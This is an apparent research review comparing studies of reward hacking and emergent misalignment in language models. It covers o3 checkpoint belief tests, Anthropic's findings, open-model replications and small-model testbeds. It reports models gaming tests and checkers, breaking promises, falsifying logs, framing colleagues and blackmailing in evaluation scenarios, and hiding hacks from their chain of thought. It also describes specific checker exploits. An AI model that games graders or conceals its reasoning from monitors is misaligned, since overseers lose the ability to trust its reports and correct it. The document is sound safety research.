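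Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to give the model the new belief, because a capable model may suspect a test if the belief appears in its prompt, and act accordingly. Suppose the documents say that OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts to write loops that way. It may be doing so to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. To separate these explanations, the documents also say that a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences swapped.

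If f is the style in question, the measure is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival does not) − logit(rate of f when the rival prefers f and the grader does not)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit is there because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, and a plain difference would make a strong influence look weak.

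OpenAI and Apollo applied this to four checkpoints of the o3 run. They used three harmless matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that served as a control. For each checkpoint, they retrained one copy for every combination of the three styles, the six possible pairs of authorities, and the two directions for each pair. This made 36 copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all. Each copy then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

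On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones against every rival. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, but it is not decisive, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations separately, and none accounted for the trend. The trend was strong on short Python problems and mixed on longer agentic exercises, which are closer to what people use agents for.

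They then tested honesty with Broken Promises, in which a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a tool it needs to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
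|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the difference is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became more honest only when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, whichever authority wanted honesty, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. A second test, on falsifying logs, gave the same pattern.

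It is less certain how well the method measures a general disposition. To validate it, Højmark and colleagues built model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unwanted trait so that it can be studied. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did already lean towards the grader. Two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained independently provided a better check. For one style on short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version.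 For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had picked up less reward-seeking.

Jose and Stastny give a reason for caution about the documents. They used the same technique to convince a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended that view when questioned, but after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model without the documents. This failure does not apply directly to the retrained o3 checkpoints, which had no further RL after their documents, but it shows that a model can profess a belief without the belief having the expected effects. Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than the size of any single gap, because every checkpoint received the same documents and most flaws in them should affect early and late copies alike.

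### Why Anthropic and OpenAI found different things

Anthropic's model learned to reward hack and became broadly misaligned. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the o3 checkpoints taking on a misaligned persona, such as the cartoonish villain that sometimes appears in work on emergent misalignment. They ran two of Anthropic's evaluations (the questions about goals and a set of questions from the original insecure-code study) and saw no misaligned answers or reasoning.

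OpenAI's o3 result is consistent with Anthropic's claim, which is about what happens once a model has learned to hack. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed across o3's training environments stayed very low over the period they studied. When MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented hacking in Anthropic's control condition, their model did not become misaligned either.

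The tests differed too. The two evaluations that OpenAI borrowed consist of questions, and Anthropic's model still misbehaved as an agent after it had learned to answer chat questions well. Although OpenAI's checkpoints showed no villainous persona, the late one falsified logs in 95.2% of attempts. When it did, its reasoning gave no clear motive and often dwelt on what would count as passing.

Other differences are hard to assess from outside. The companies began with different pretrained models and used different environments, most of them secret. Anthropic's model had read or been told about specific exploits, while o3 had to find any for itself. A fair comparison would require training OpenAI's starting model in environments with known flaws until it hacked reliably, then running all six of Anthropic's evaluations on it. Only OpenAI could do that with o3. Anyone can try it with open models,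 but attempts have given mixed results.

My reading aside, the two sets of findings fit together reasonably well if RL can teach more than one kind of lesson.

A model that earns its reward by cheating may start breaking rules in general, while one that earns it mostly honestly may still learn to work out what the grader wants and prioritize it. The o3 results suggest the second outcome, but they come from a single run.

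### Questions about training and the access they need

All three studies required access to more than a finished model, and each needed a different part of that access. They raise five questions about training.

| Question | Least access that would answer it | Closest published attempt |
|---|---|---|
| When does a behaviour first appear? | Closely spaced checkpoints from one run | Metagaming and reward-seeking in o3 |
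| Which environments cause it? | Environments, graders and logged rollouts, plus the means to rerun training with some environments removed or repaired | Anthropic's runs with and without hacking |
| Does safety training remove it or hide it? | Checkpoints from before and after safety training, with their reasoning, and the means to retrain them or inspect their internal activity | Late o3 checkpoint against the released o3 |
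| Does the model stop putting it into words? | Full chains of thought and internal activity over time, and a record of whether any grader read the reasoning | Anthropic's monitoring of internal activity during RL |
| How does it grow with the amount of RL? | Checkpoints with the computing power spent on each, ideally from several runs of different sizes | Early and late o3 checkpoints |

Outsiders can study when a behaviour appears during training if they accept a small model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) ran the same 76 tasks on 16 released checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 13 of them from the middle of its RL run. The tasks test for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or resources because they help with almost any goal. Researchers who do their own fine-tuning can save checkpoints as often as they like, and *Overtrained,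 Not Misaligned* (2026) used about eight for each pass through the training data. Outsiders cannot choose how often checkpoints are saved for a closed model.

None of the three studies traces a behaviour to particular environments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could rule out alignment environments as the source of o3's remarks about alignment tests, because the training run included none, but they don't identify which tasks rewarded metagaming. Logged rollouts would narrow the search by showing on which tasks reasoning about graders correlated with high reward. Establishing that those tasks caused the behaviour would require retraining from an early checkpoint without them, which is expensive even for a developer.

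The hardest question in the table may be whether safety training removes a behaviour or hides it. In their 2025 project, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason from a written set of rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more aware of being tested, which by itself reduces such actions. The belief test could help separate the two explanations. All four o3 checkpoints in the reward-seeking study predate safety training. If researchers gave the released o3 the same documents and it went back to breaking promises once it believed the grader would reward that, this would suggest that safety training had hidden the behaviour rather than removed it.

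When a behaviour disappears from the chain of thought, researchers need another way to detect it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Researchers also need to know whether training put pressure on the written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to make it more presentable. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses RL runs in which OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chain of thought of recent models, and notes that Anthropic has made the same error.

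Comparing early and late checkpoints gives only a rough idea of the effect of the amount of RL, because the mix of tasks and the model's abilities may also change over a run. Several runs with the same tasks but different amounts of computing power would be better evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examines how easily one can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and how this changes as the amount of RL increases.

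### Evidence from joint work

A developer and an outside group worked together on both o3 studies, which affects how far readers should trust them. By OpenAI's account of the 2025 project, it did most of the training and supplied the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments, and could read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini at a limited rate until the project ended. The reward-seeking study had a similar division of work. Six of its eight authors are from Apollo, but Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did most of the training.

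The arrangement has advantages over a developer's own report. Apollo's staff chose many of the tests and read the transcripts, and they have less reason than OpenAI to prefer a flattering answer. The published results include a figure of 87% for broken promises, which a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have released.

OpenAI still decided which run to open and which checkpoints to share. No rule requires developers to study their runs this way or to publish what they find, so the published cases may be unusual, and outsiders cannot tell in which direction. Publication can also come late, as with the reward-seeking study, which appeared in July 2026, more than a year after o3's public release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say more recent runs have shown the same rise in metagaming, but they give detailed figures only for o3.

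Because developers keep their training environments secret, readers can't judge whether Anthropic's flawed coding tasks resemble those at other companies, or whether some unusual task taught o3 to look for graders. Knowing both would help predict whether the next model will turn out the same way.

Nobody has independently repeated any of the three studies on the original models and environments. The error bars in the reward-seeking study reflect the number of responses sampled, about 300 per condition in the honesty test. They don't measure how much the results might have differed if OpenAI had trained o3 again. On an open model, such differences can be large. Jose and Stastny trained reward hackers several times with the same recipe, and their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. In some runs, the model never learned to hack. They could repeat the training because each run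 took only 24 steps, whereas OpenAI is unlikely to repeat months of frontier training to measure this variation.

Højmark and colleagues want developers to make such checks routine. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls for audits of checkpoints during training as well as tests after release. Evaluators embedded at the companies could do part of this work. Redwood had less access than that when it reviewed the accidental grading. Its reviewer discussed OpenAI's analysis with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with it, and offered to review similar documents from other companies. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument or ask for a missing figure, but has to rely on the company for the list of affected runs.

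## Attempts to reproduce a developer's finding on open models

Outside researchers who doubt a developer's result, or want to build on it, can try to repeat the experiment on a model that anyone can download. Several groups have tried this with Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to reward hack in coding environments also misbehaves in unrelated situations. All of them had to use substitutes for parts of the experiment that Anthropic keeps private, and their results range from no broad misalignment to clear broad misalignment.

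### Rebuilding the experiment from public parts

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, made what they believe was the first such attempt. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. To study how reward hacking leads to misalignment, they needed a model in which it does. But they had no access to Claude's weights and didn't know the details of Anthropic's environments or the training around them. They couldn't tell whether the effect would appear in other models or depended on something specific to Anthropic, and this blocked follow-up work.

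They used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Because Olmo 3 comes with checkpoints from every stage of training, the team could insert synthetic documents between pretraining and RL, roughly where Anthropic had put them, without paying for pretraining. GPT-OSS is more capable, but OpenAI released only the finished models.

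They used competitive programming problems as environments and left open three known ways to make the tests report success without a working solution. They chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores only about 5% on them, so honest attempts rarely passed the tests. A rollout earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format. They trained with DAPO, an RL method that refines GRPO.

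The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways, as in Anthropic's experiment. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the team trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits, briefly trained it to follow instructions, and then ran RL with prompts that didn't mention the exploits. The team did two runs per model in the document setting, which differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during a run.

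Reward hacking was easy to reproduce. In the prompted setting, all four models learned it under most of the configurations tried. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned it in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

### Inconsistent misalignment

The misalignment results were much less consistent. The table shows the four most misaligned runs from the main prompted experiment and all the document-trained runs that learned to hack. Monitor Disruption is the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's tests, and Frame Colleague is the one with the trading assistant. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point during RL.

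| Setting | Run | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, KL penalty | 2% | 18% | 4.3% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B, no KL penalty | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B, no KL penalty | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first seed | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second seed | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
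| Documents | Olmo 32B, first seed | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second seed | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Nearly all the misalignment comes from these two scenarios. On the plain questions that make up the rest of the aggregate, models in the table's prompted runs gave misaligned answers 1% to 3.5% of the time. Golechha and colleagues hand-picked transcripts of egregious behavior, but most runs contain few such transcripts.

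The team dropped two of Anthropic's six tests. One is a question about the model's goals, and the original grader marked open models down for replies such as "I do not have goals". The other is a simple cipher, which most of these models can't decode. The published aggregates seem to count the dropped tests as zeros, because each equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six. Dividing by four instead gives about 6% to 10% for the prompted runs and 19% for the highest document-trained run. These figures are still modest, but they are 1.5 times the published ones.

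Anthropic's model had done badly on the test of goals, so leaving out that test makes the two studies harder to compare. Golechha and colleagues had good reason to change the grading, though, because the original graders sometimes misclassified a small model's garbled or confused text as scheming. Instead, they used a single strict grader, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that flags only clear ill intent, such as power-seeking or deliberate harm.

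Whether a rise of a few points is small depends on how high these models can score. When the team fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, its aggregate score rose by only about 4 points. Olmo may show little misalignment on these tests however researchers try to induce it.

The study includes a control in which the same RL ran with the exploits disabled. Compared with this control, the rise in misalignment was significant for the document-trained Olmo 32B but less certain for Olmo 7B, because the control had itself drifted slightly towards misalignment. The table also includes a prompted Olmo 7B run without a KL penalty that scored 18% on Frame Colleague, the same as the run with the penalty. In reply to a reader, the team confirmed that Olmo 7B had not learned to hack without the penalty in the main experiment. If that reply describes the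 run in the table, something other than hacking produced its score. However, an appendix shows an Olmo 7B run without the penalty that did hack, so the two may be different runs.

Training on the synthetic documents raised aggregate misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, whereas Anthropic had reported no such rise in its model. The highest aggregate, 14.8%, came from a configuration mistake that also gave document-trained models the hints from the prompted setting. With both the documents and the hints, one Olmo 7B run framed its colleague 71% of the time, while GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its control.

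### The KL penalty and unspoken hacking

The KL penalty led to a finding that Anthropic had not reported. In its textbook form, the penalty subtracts β × KL from the quantity that training maximises, where β sets the penalty's strength. KL is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the text the model writes, where p is the probability that the model in training gives to that text and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Golechha and colleagues mostly compared β = 0 with β = 0.02.

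Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their chain of thought more often described an honest attempt at the problem, even though the final code contained the exploit. Without the penalty, the reasoning more often mentioned the hack.

A likely mechanism follows from the formula. Suppose the model in training announces the exploit in half of its rollouts, and the starting model would have done so in one of a thousand. In those rollouts, the announcement adds ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, to the KL term, a penalty of about 0.12 at β = 0.02. The exploit also raises the KL term, but it adds 4 points of reward. The announcement adds no reward if the model can write the exploit without it, so training removes the announcement.

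One reader of the study took a released checkpoint, deleted all of its reasoning and let it continue, and it still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. For that model at least, the hacking did not depend on the reasoning. The original finding came from a few pairs of runs, but the same team later repeated the comparison with three seeds per setting and got the same difference.

The AISI team saw more misalignment when the model reasoned openly about its hack. They suggest that a model that hacks without mentioning it may have memorised a trick, which would affect the rest of its behaviour less. If so, whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour could depend on β, a setting that developers rarely disclose, and an outsider trying to match Anthropic's experiment has to guess its value.

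### Varied environments and no hints

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) departed further from the original setup. Yudelson and Ivanov, who were MATS fellows mentored by Ryan Greenblatt, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model. They used no synthetic documents and never told the models that exploits existed, so the models had to find them during RL.

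Yudelson and Ivanov also wanted exploits that a model couldn't simply memorise, unlike the three in the AISI environments, each of which worked on every problem. They combined existing coding environments with several of their own, in which tests ran differently from task to task, so a model had to look at the task before it could cheat. Both models still found one exploit that worked throughout one of the custom environments, but neither came to rely on it.

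Both models learned to hack reliably, GPT-OSS more so than Kimi. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced it. The hacking carried over to some environments outside the training set, including a game against a strong chess program that the model could win by cheating. In another new environment, the model could gain by obtaining more processors than it should have had. GPT-OSS hacked this task more often as training went on, mainly using a method the researchers had not expected.

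In an unfamiliar environment, however, the trained models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they seldom looked for the file that computed the reward, though they could have found it and seen how to exploit it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to seek reward.

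Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment. Scores on Anthropic's six tests were near zero before and after training, except on Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The questions from the original insecure-code study produced misaligned answers about 1% of the time. Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long scenarios and has another model grade the transcripts, showed no significant change in GPT-OSS.

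Anthropic had reduced misalignment by telling its model that hacking was acceptable, so the researchers then tried to cause misalignment by telling a model that already hacked that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. The model's reward dropped temporarily, then recovered as it resumed hacking. After about 50 further training steps with this prompt, the model hacked slightly more on one outside test but showed no misalignment. The temporary drop in reward suggests that the instruction affected the model, although its reasoning never mentioned the instruction. The experiment would have been stronger if the prohibition had been in place from the start of training, before the model had learned to hack.

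### A clear effect in Llama

A later attempt in September 2026 did reproduce Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny needed a reward-hacking model for their study of synthetic documents, so they built a small environment of 103 programming problems whose tests are wrong, so an honest solution cannot pass. The system prompt hints at a few exploits. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, with GRPO for 24 steps.

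Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, and only in runs where it learned to. Runs in a repaired version of the environment served as a further control. Inoculation prompting also worked, as it had at Anthropic, reducing misalignment scores to about the level of models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues had found no such benefit when they tried six variants of the prompt on Olmo 7B. If anything, the prompts that permitted hacking gave the worst results on the two agentic scenarios, but the rates were low and the error bars wide.

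Jose and Stastny's scores, 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers, aren't directly comparable with AISI's few per cent because they measure different things. Eight of the ten components in Jose and Stastny's average are ratings by Petri's grader, including one for anything that "warrants attention for any reason". A model can score well above zero on this scale without doing anything the strict AISI grader would flag. The comparison between hacking and non-hacking runs within their study is sound, but the scores don't show that Llama is several times as misaligned as Olmo.

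### The experiments side by side

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues (Anthropic) | Golechha and colleagues (AISI) | Yudelson and Ivanov (MATS) | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased Anthropic model | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Starting point | Pretrained, with a short warm-up on coding transcripts | Olmo: before preference training and RL. GPT-OSS: finished model | Finished models | Finished chat model |
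| Environments | Real production coding tasks | Programming contests with three exploits | Varied coding tasks with many exploits | 103 impossible programming problems with a few exploits |
| Prior knowledge of exploits | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt, or both by accident | None | Prompt, with added documents in some runs |
| RL method | Many details unpublished | DAPO, with and without a KL penalty | RL with a curriculum, no KL penalty | GRPO, 24 steps |
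| Result | Hacking on nearly every task, misalignment on all six tests | Consistent hacking, inconsistent misalignment | Hacking that partly generalises, almost no misalignment | Nearly 100% hacking, clear misalignment |

No two columns differ in only one row, so any of the differences might account for the results, though the evidence is stronger against some of them.

### Why the results might differ

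GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 may resist emergent misalignment more than other models. They aren't immune, since both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. But they might still resist it under RL, where a model learns from its own attempts rather than someone else's. The AISI results partly fit this, since GPT-OSS 120B changed least in the prompted setting.

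In the comments on the MATS study, one reader suggested that models already trained to reason at length are harder to corrupt in this way. The table is consistent with that, since Llama 3.3, Olmo as AISI used it, and Anthropic's pretrained model had not been through the long RL on reasoning used to train GPT-OSS and Kimi. But the reader relied partly on unpublished results, and the models also differ in their safety training.

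Several people have proposed that Claude has a more consistent character than open models, so that bad behaviour in one context spreads to others. Golechha and colleagues suggest something similar and note that many open models struggle even to give their own names. I find this explanation hard to reconcile with the original experiment, which began with a pretrained model that had no settled assistant character.

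Differences between the training environments may also explain the mixed results. The MATS environments had the most varied exploits among the open studies and produced almost no misalignment, while Jose and Stastny's had a few fixed exploits and produced a clear effect. The AISI team had expected the opposite, because a model that can't memorise a few tricks would have to learn something more general. Perhaps a model that meets many exploits learns them as separate skills, while one that repeats a single trick comes to treat cheating as part of its identity. Yudelson and Ivanov call this idea somewhat post hoc, and they doubt that their environments are more varied than Anthropic's. The narrow focus on software can't explain their null result either, since the other experiments also used coding tasks.

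Synthetic documents aren't necessary for misalignment, since Anthropic, AISI, and Jose and Stastny all found it in runs without them. But in every RL experiment in the table that produced misalignment, researchers told the model about the exploits beforehand, in documents or in the prompt. The MATS models found theirs unaided. A description may lead the model to see the exploits as examples of reward hacking, which its pretraining data associates with bad AI systems, whereas a model that finds a shortcut itself may learn only the shortcut. This seems to me the most promising of the explanations here, but it can't be complete, because AISI gave GPT-OSS 120B the same hints and saw little effect.

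Weak training is a better explanation for some failures than for others. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that two small Qwen models trained with RL learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A model that never hacks can't be used to study what hacking leads to. The MATS run on Kimi K2.5 also had problems, because the model was less inclined to hack at the start and the settings were hard to tune. GPT-OSS hacked robustly, although it produced random text in a small fraction of rollouts near the end of its run, and Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run.

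More training on the same tasks might not have helped, because the model stops changing once every rollout hacks successfully. In Jose and Stastny's document-trained models, misalignment stayed flat from then until the end of the run. The MATS environments were more varied and took longer to learn, so a longer run could have changed the result.

Another commenter on the MATS study thought that earlier safety training might protect a model. Kimi K2.5's developers rewarded it for helpfulness and similar qualities during RL, and OpenAI probably did something comparable, which could have weakened the link between cheating and being bad in general. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was also a finished assistant, and it became misaligned within 24 steps. Golechha and colleagues suspect that some character training before RL might even increase the effect. Because Olmo is fully open, researchers could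 test this directly by running the same hacking RL on its checkpoints from before and after preference training. When a reader asked the AISI team about the later checkpoint, the team said they hadn't tried it but didn't expect it to make a significant difference.

### How many runs are enough

Chance alone could produce some of these disagreements. Suppose hacking leads to misalignment in half of all runs with some recipe. A team that runs two seeds then has a one in four chance of seeing no misalignment. In general, if the effect appears with probability p in each run, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n.

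| Share of runs that show the effect | Both of two seeds miss it | All five seeds miss it | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 14 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, two runs with no effect rule out only an effect that appears in more than about 78% of runs. Yudelson and Ivanov seem to have done one main run for each model, and they list too few seeds as one possible reason for their result.

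Having few training runs also limits what positive results can show. AISI trained two Olmo 7B models on documents with identical settings, and one framed a colleague in 65% of attempts while the other did so in 39%. Asking each model more questions would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show what the rate would be in a third training run.

For that, researchers have to treat each run, rather than each answer, as one data point. One way is a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With two runs in each group, there are only six divisions, and two of them are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.33 and no result could be significant. Jose and Stastny compared five runs with four when they tested whether synthetic documents made reward hackers worse. That allows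 126 divisions and a smallest possible p-value of 0.008. They got that value because every hacker trained on the documents scored above every hacker that wasn't.

They could do nine runs because each was short. AISI ran most of its training on Isambard, a British national supercomputer, and still made only two document-trained runs per model. Even a second run on a model as large as Kimi K2.5 is a serious expense for an outside group.

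### What a failed reproduction can show

A failed reproduction is informative only if the model learned to hack, which excludes EleutherAI's unprompted runs and AISI's document-trained GPT-OSS models. The model must also be able to show misalignment on the tests used, and the insecure-code fine-tuning helps establish that it can. GPT-OSS 120B in the MATS study meets both conditions, so its result is good evidence that reward hacking does not automatically make a model broadly misaligned, at least when the model finds the exploits for itself.

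Other work supports this narrower conclusion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI tested reward-hacking versions of its own o3-mini and GPT-4o, and neither gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to hack by imitating examples. Its hacking score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100, while broad misalignment stayed at or below 1.4%. Although the reward-hacking GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on that evaluation, an internal feature that OpenAI associates with a toxic persona was more active in it than in the ordinary model. Outsiders could look for a similar change in an open model, but the MATS null result is based only on behaviour.

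The open experiments changed the model, the environments and much of the training at once, and any of these changes could explain a null result. The experiments therefore don't show that Anthropic was wrong about its own model. Yudelson and Ivanov say their result is almost no evidence against the idea that reward hacking could lead to dangerous misalignment in future models.

The published attempts may also be a biased sample. A commenter on the MATS study wrote that, as far as they knew, a number of private attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack through RL had failed, some of them before Anthropic's paper, and had gone unpublished for that reason. This is hearsay, and the commenter gave no groups, models, methods or numbers, so readers can't tell whether those models even learned to hack. The claim is plausible, though, because a null result from an improvised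 training run is hard to interpret and even harder to publish. If it's true, the effect is rarer than the published record suggests.

Outside researchers could settle part of the question by changing one factor at a time. They could train Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS 120B in both Jose and Stastny's environment and the MATS ones, with and without hints. Running each of these eight combinations with five seeds would take 40 runs. Most of the materials exist. Golechha and colleagues released their environments, documents, settings and some of their checkpoints, but not the training code, which depends on AISI's internal systems. Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models but share their environments only on request, because they fear a developer might collect public environments in bulk and train on ones designed to encourage cheating. The only comparison outsiders can't make is training an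 open model in Anthropic's production environments, or Anthropic's pretrained model in their own.

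## Experiments on small and distilled models

Most outside groups can't afford forty training runs on models the size of Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS 120B, so they usually train something smaller and hope the result also holds for a frontier agent. Some use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the recorded work of a stronger agent, and study that model in place of an agent they can't train.

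### Limits of memory and money

Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and the running averages that the training software keeps. That comes to 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 224 gigabytes for one with 14 billion. An academic with four 80-gigabyte GPUs has 320 gigabytes, and generating rollouts uses part of that. LoRA needs far less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed, but the rollouts still cost money.

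EleutherAI chose Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for its RL experiments partly because they fitted its computing budget. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the largest size, they lacked the resources to finish two of their four experiments and reported scores that had not yet stabilized.

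Besides costing less, small open models let researchers run RL themselves and measure the model's behaviour before and after. Çağatan and Zhao point out that frontier models have typically already been through RL on code and mathematics with undisclosed methods, so an outsider can't isolate what optimising for reward did to them.

### Programming problems with built-in exploits

EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, began with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker that only that exploit can fool. In an easy case, the program passes if it contains a certain comment. In a hard one, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the program, so the program can change the inputs to ones with known answers. A second, secure checker examines every solution. If a solution passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one, the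 model has probably cheated.

When RL produced little hacking, the team switched to supervised fine-tuning. They trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still cheated about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. A researcher with access to only one of these model families could have misjudged how readily the other cheats unasked, and a frontier model may differ from both.

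An earlier study, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025), also used imitation. It fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which the assistant reward hacks, many of them about tasks unrelated to computers. The models went on to hack in unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some but not all became misaligned in other ways. Because both studies trained models on examples of cheating, neither can show whether a model would have found the exploits during RL.

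The smallest model in djinn, Qwen 3 4B, was too weak to be useful. It missed many exploits, and its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs. One exploit relied on a checker with too few tests. That checker passed the model's buggy programs, so the model scored well on this exploit, and a count of hacks would have included its honest mistakes.

Yet *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes two environments in which RL alone teaches Qwen3-4B to hack. In one, the model can overwrite the function that tests its code, and it learned to do this within 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. The other partly rewards flattery in medical conversations. Overwriting one function is much easier than most of djinn's exploits, so how small a model researchers can use depends on the environment. Cheap experiments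 are also easy for others to check. One user wrote on the funding site Manifund that the code replicates, while another, who ran it without any countermeasure, reported almost no hacking and asked for help.

EleutherAI later used an enlarged djinn, with 1,200 problems, to ask whether one can see hacking coming before it is common enough to observe. The team again fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits instead of using RL, because this allowed many more experiments, gave smoother learning curves and avoided software problems. They saved checkpoints along the way and estimated each one's rate of hacking by importance sampling. The method starts the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to a hack, lets the model continue, and corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself:

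estimated rate = average of (1 if the attempt hacks, otherwise 0) × p / q

Here p is the probability that the model under study writes the opening, and q is the probability that the source that supplied it does. Suppose the source, a copy of the model that was trained to cheat, writes an opening once in 100 attempts, and the model under study would write it once in 100,000. A hack that follows this opening then counts as a thousandth of a hack.

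Early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the model hacked about three times in 10,000 attempts, but the estimated rate was three in a billion. The trend in the estimates did predict which types of exploit would become common. However, it did so mostly by separating a model that was learning to exploit from models that weren't, which is much easier than forecasting how an RL run will go.

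The estimates were low because the openings all steered the model towards deliberate cheating, whereas the first real hacks looked accidental. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning in 35 of 56 hacks contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with only 32 of 192 later. This explanation may be more useful than the estimates themselves, because if RL follows the same course, a monitor that looks for talk of cheating would miss most of the earliest cases.

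### Reinforcement learning in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao used RL, but in much simpler environments. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, so that a language model could play them as text. In some puzzles, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, for instance, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can earn reward indefinitely by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off.

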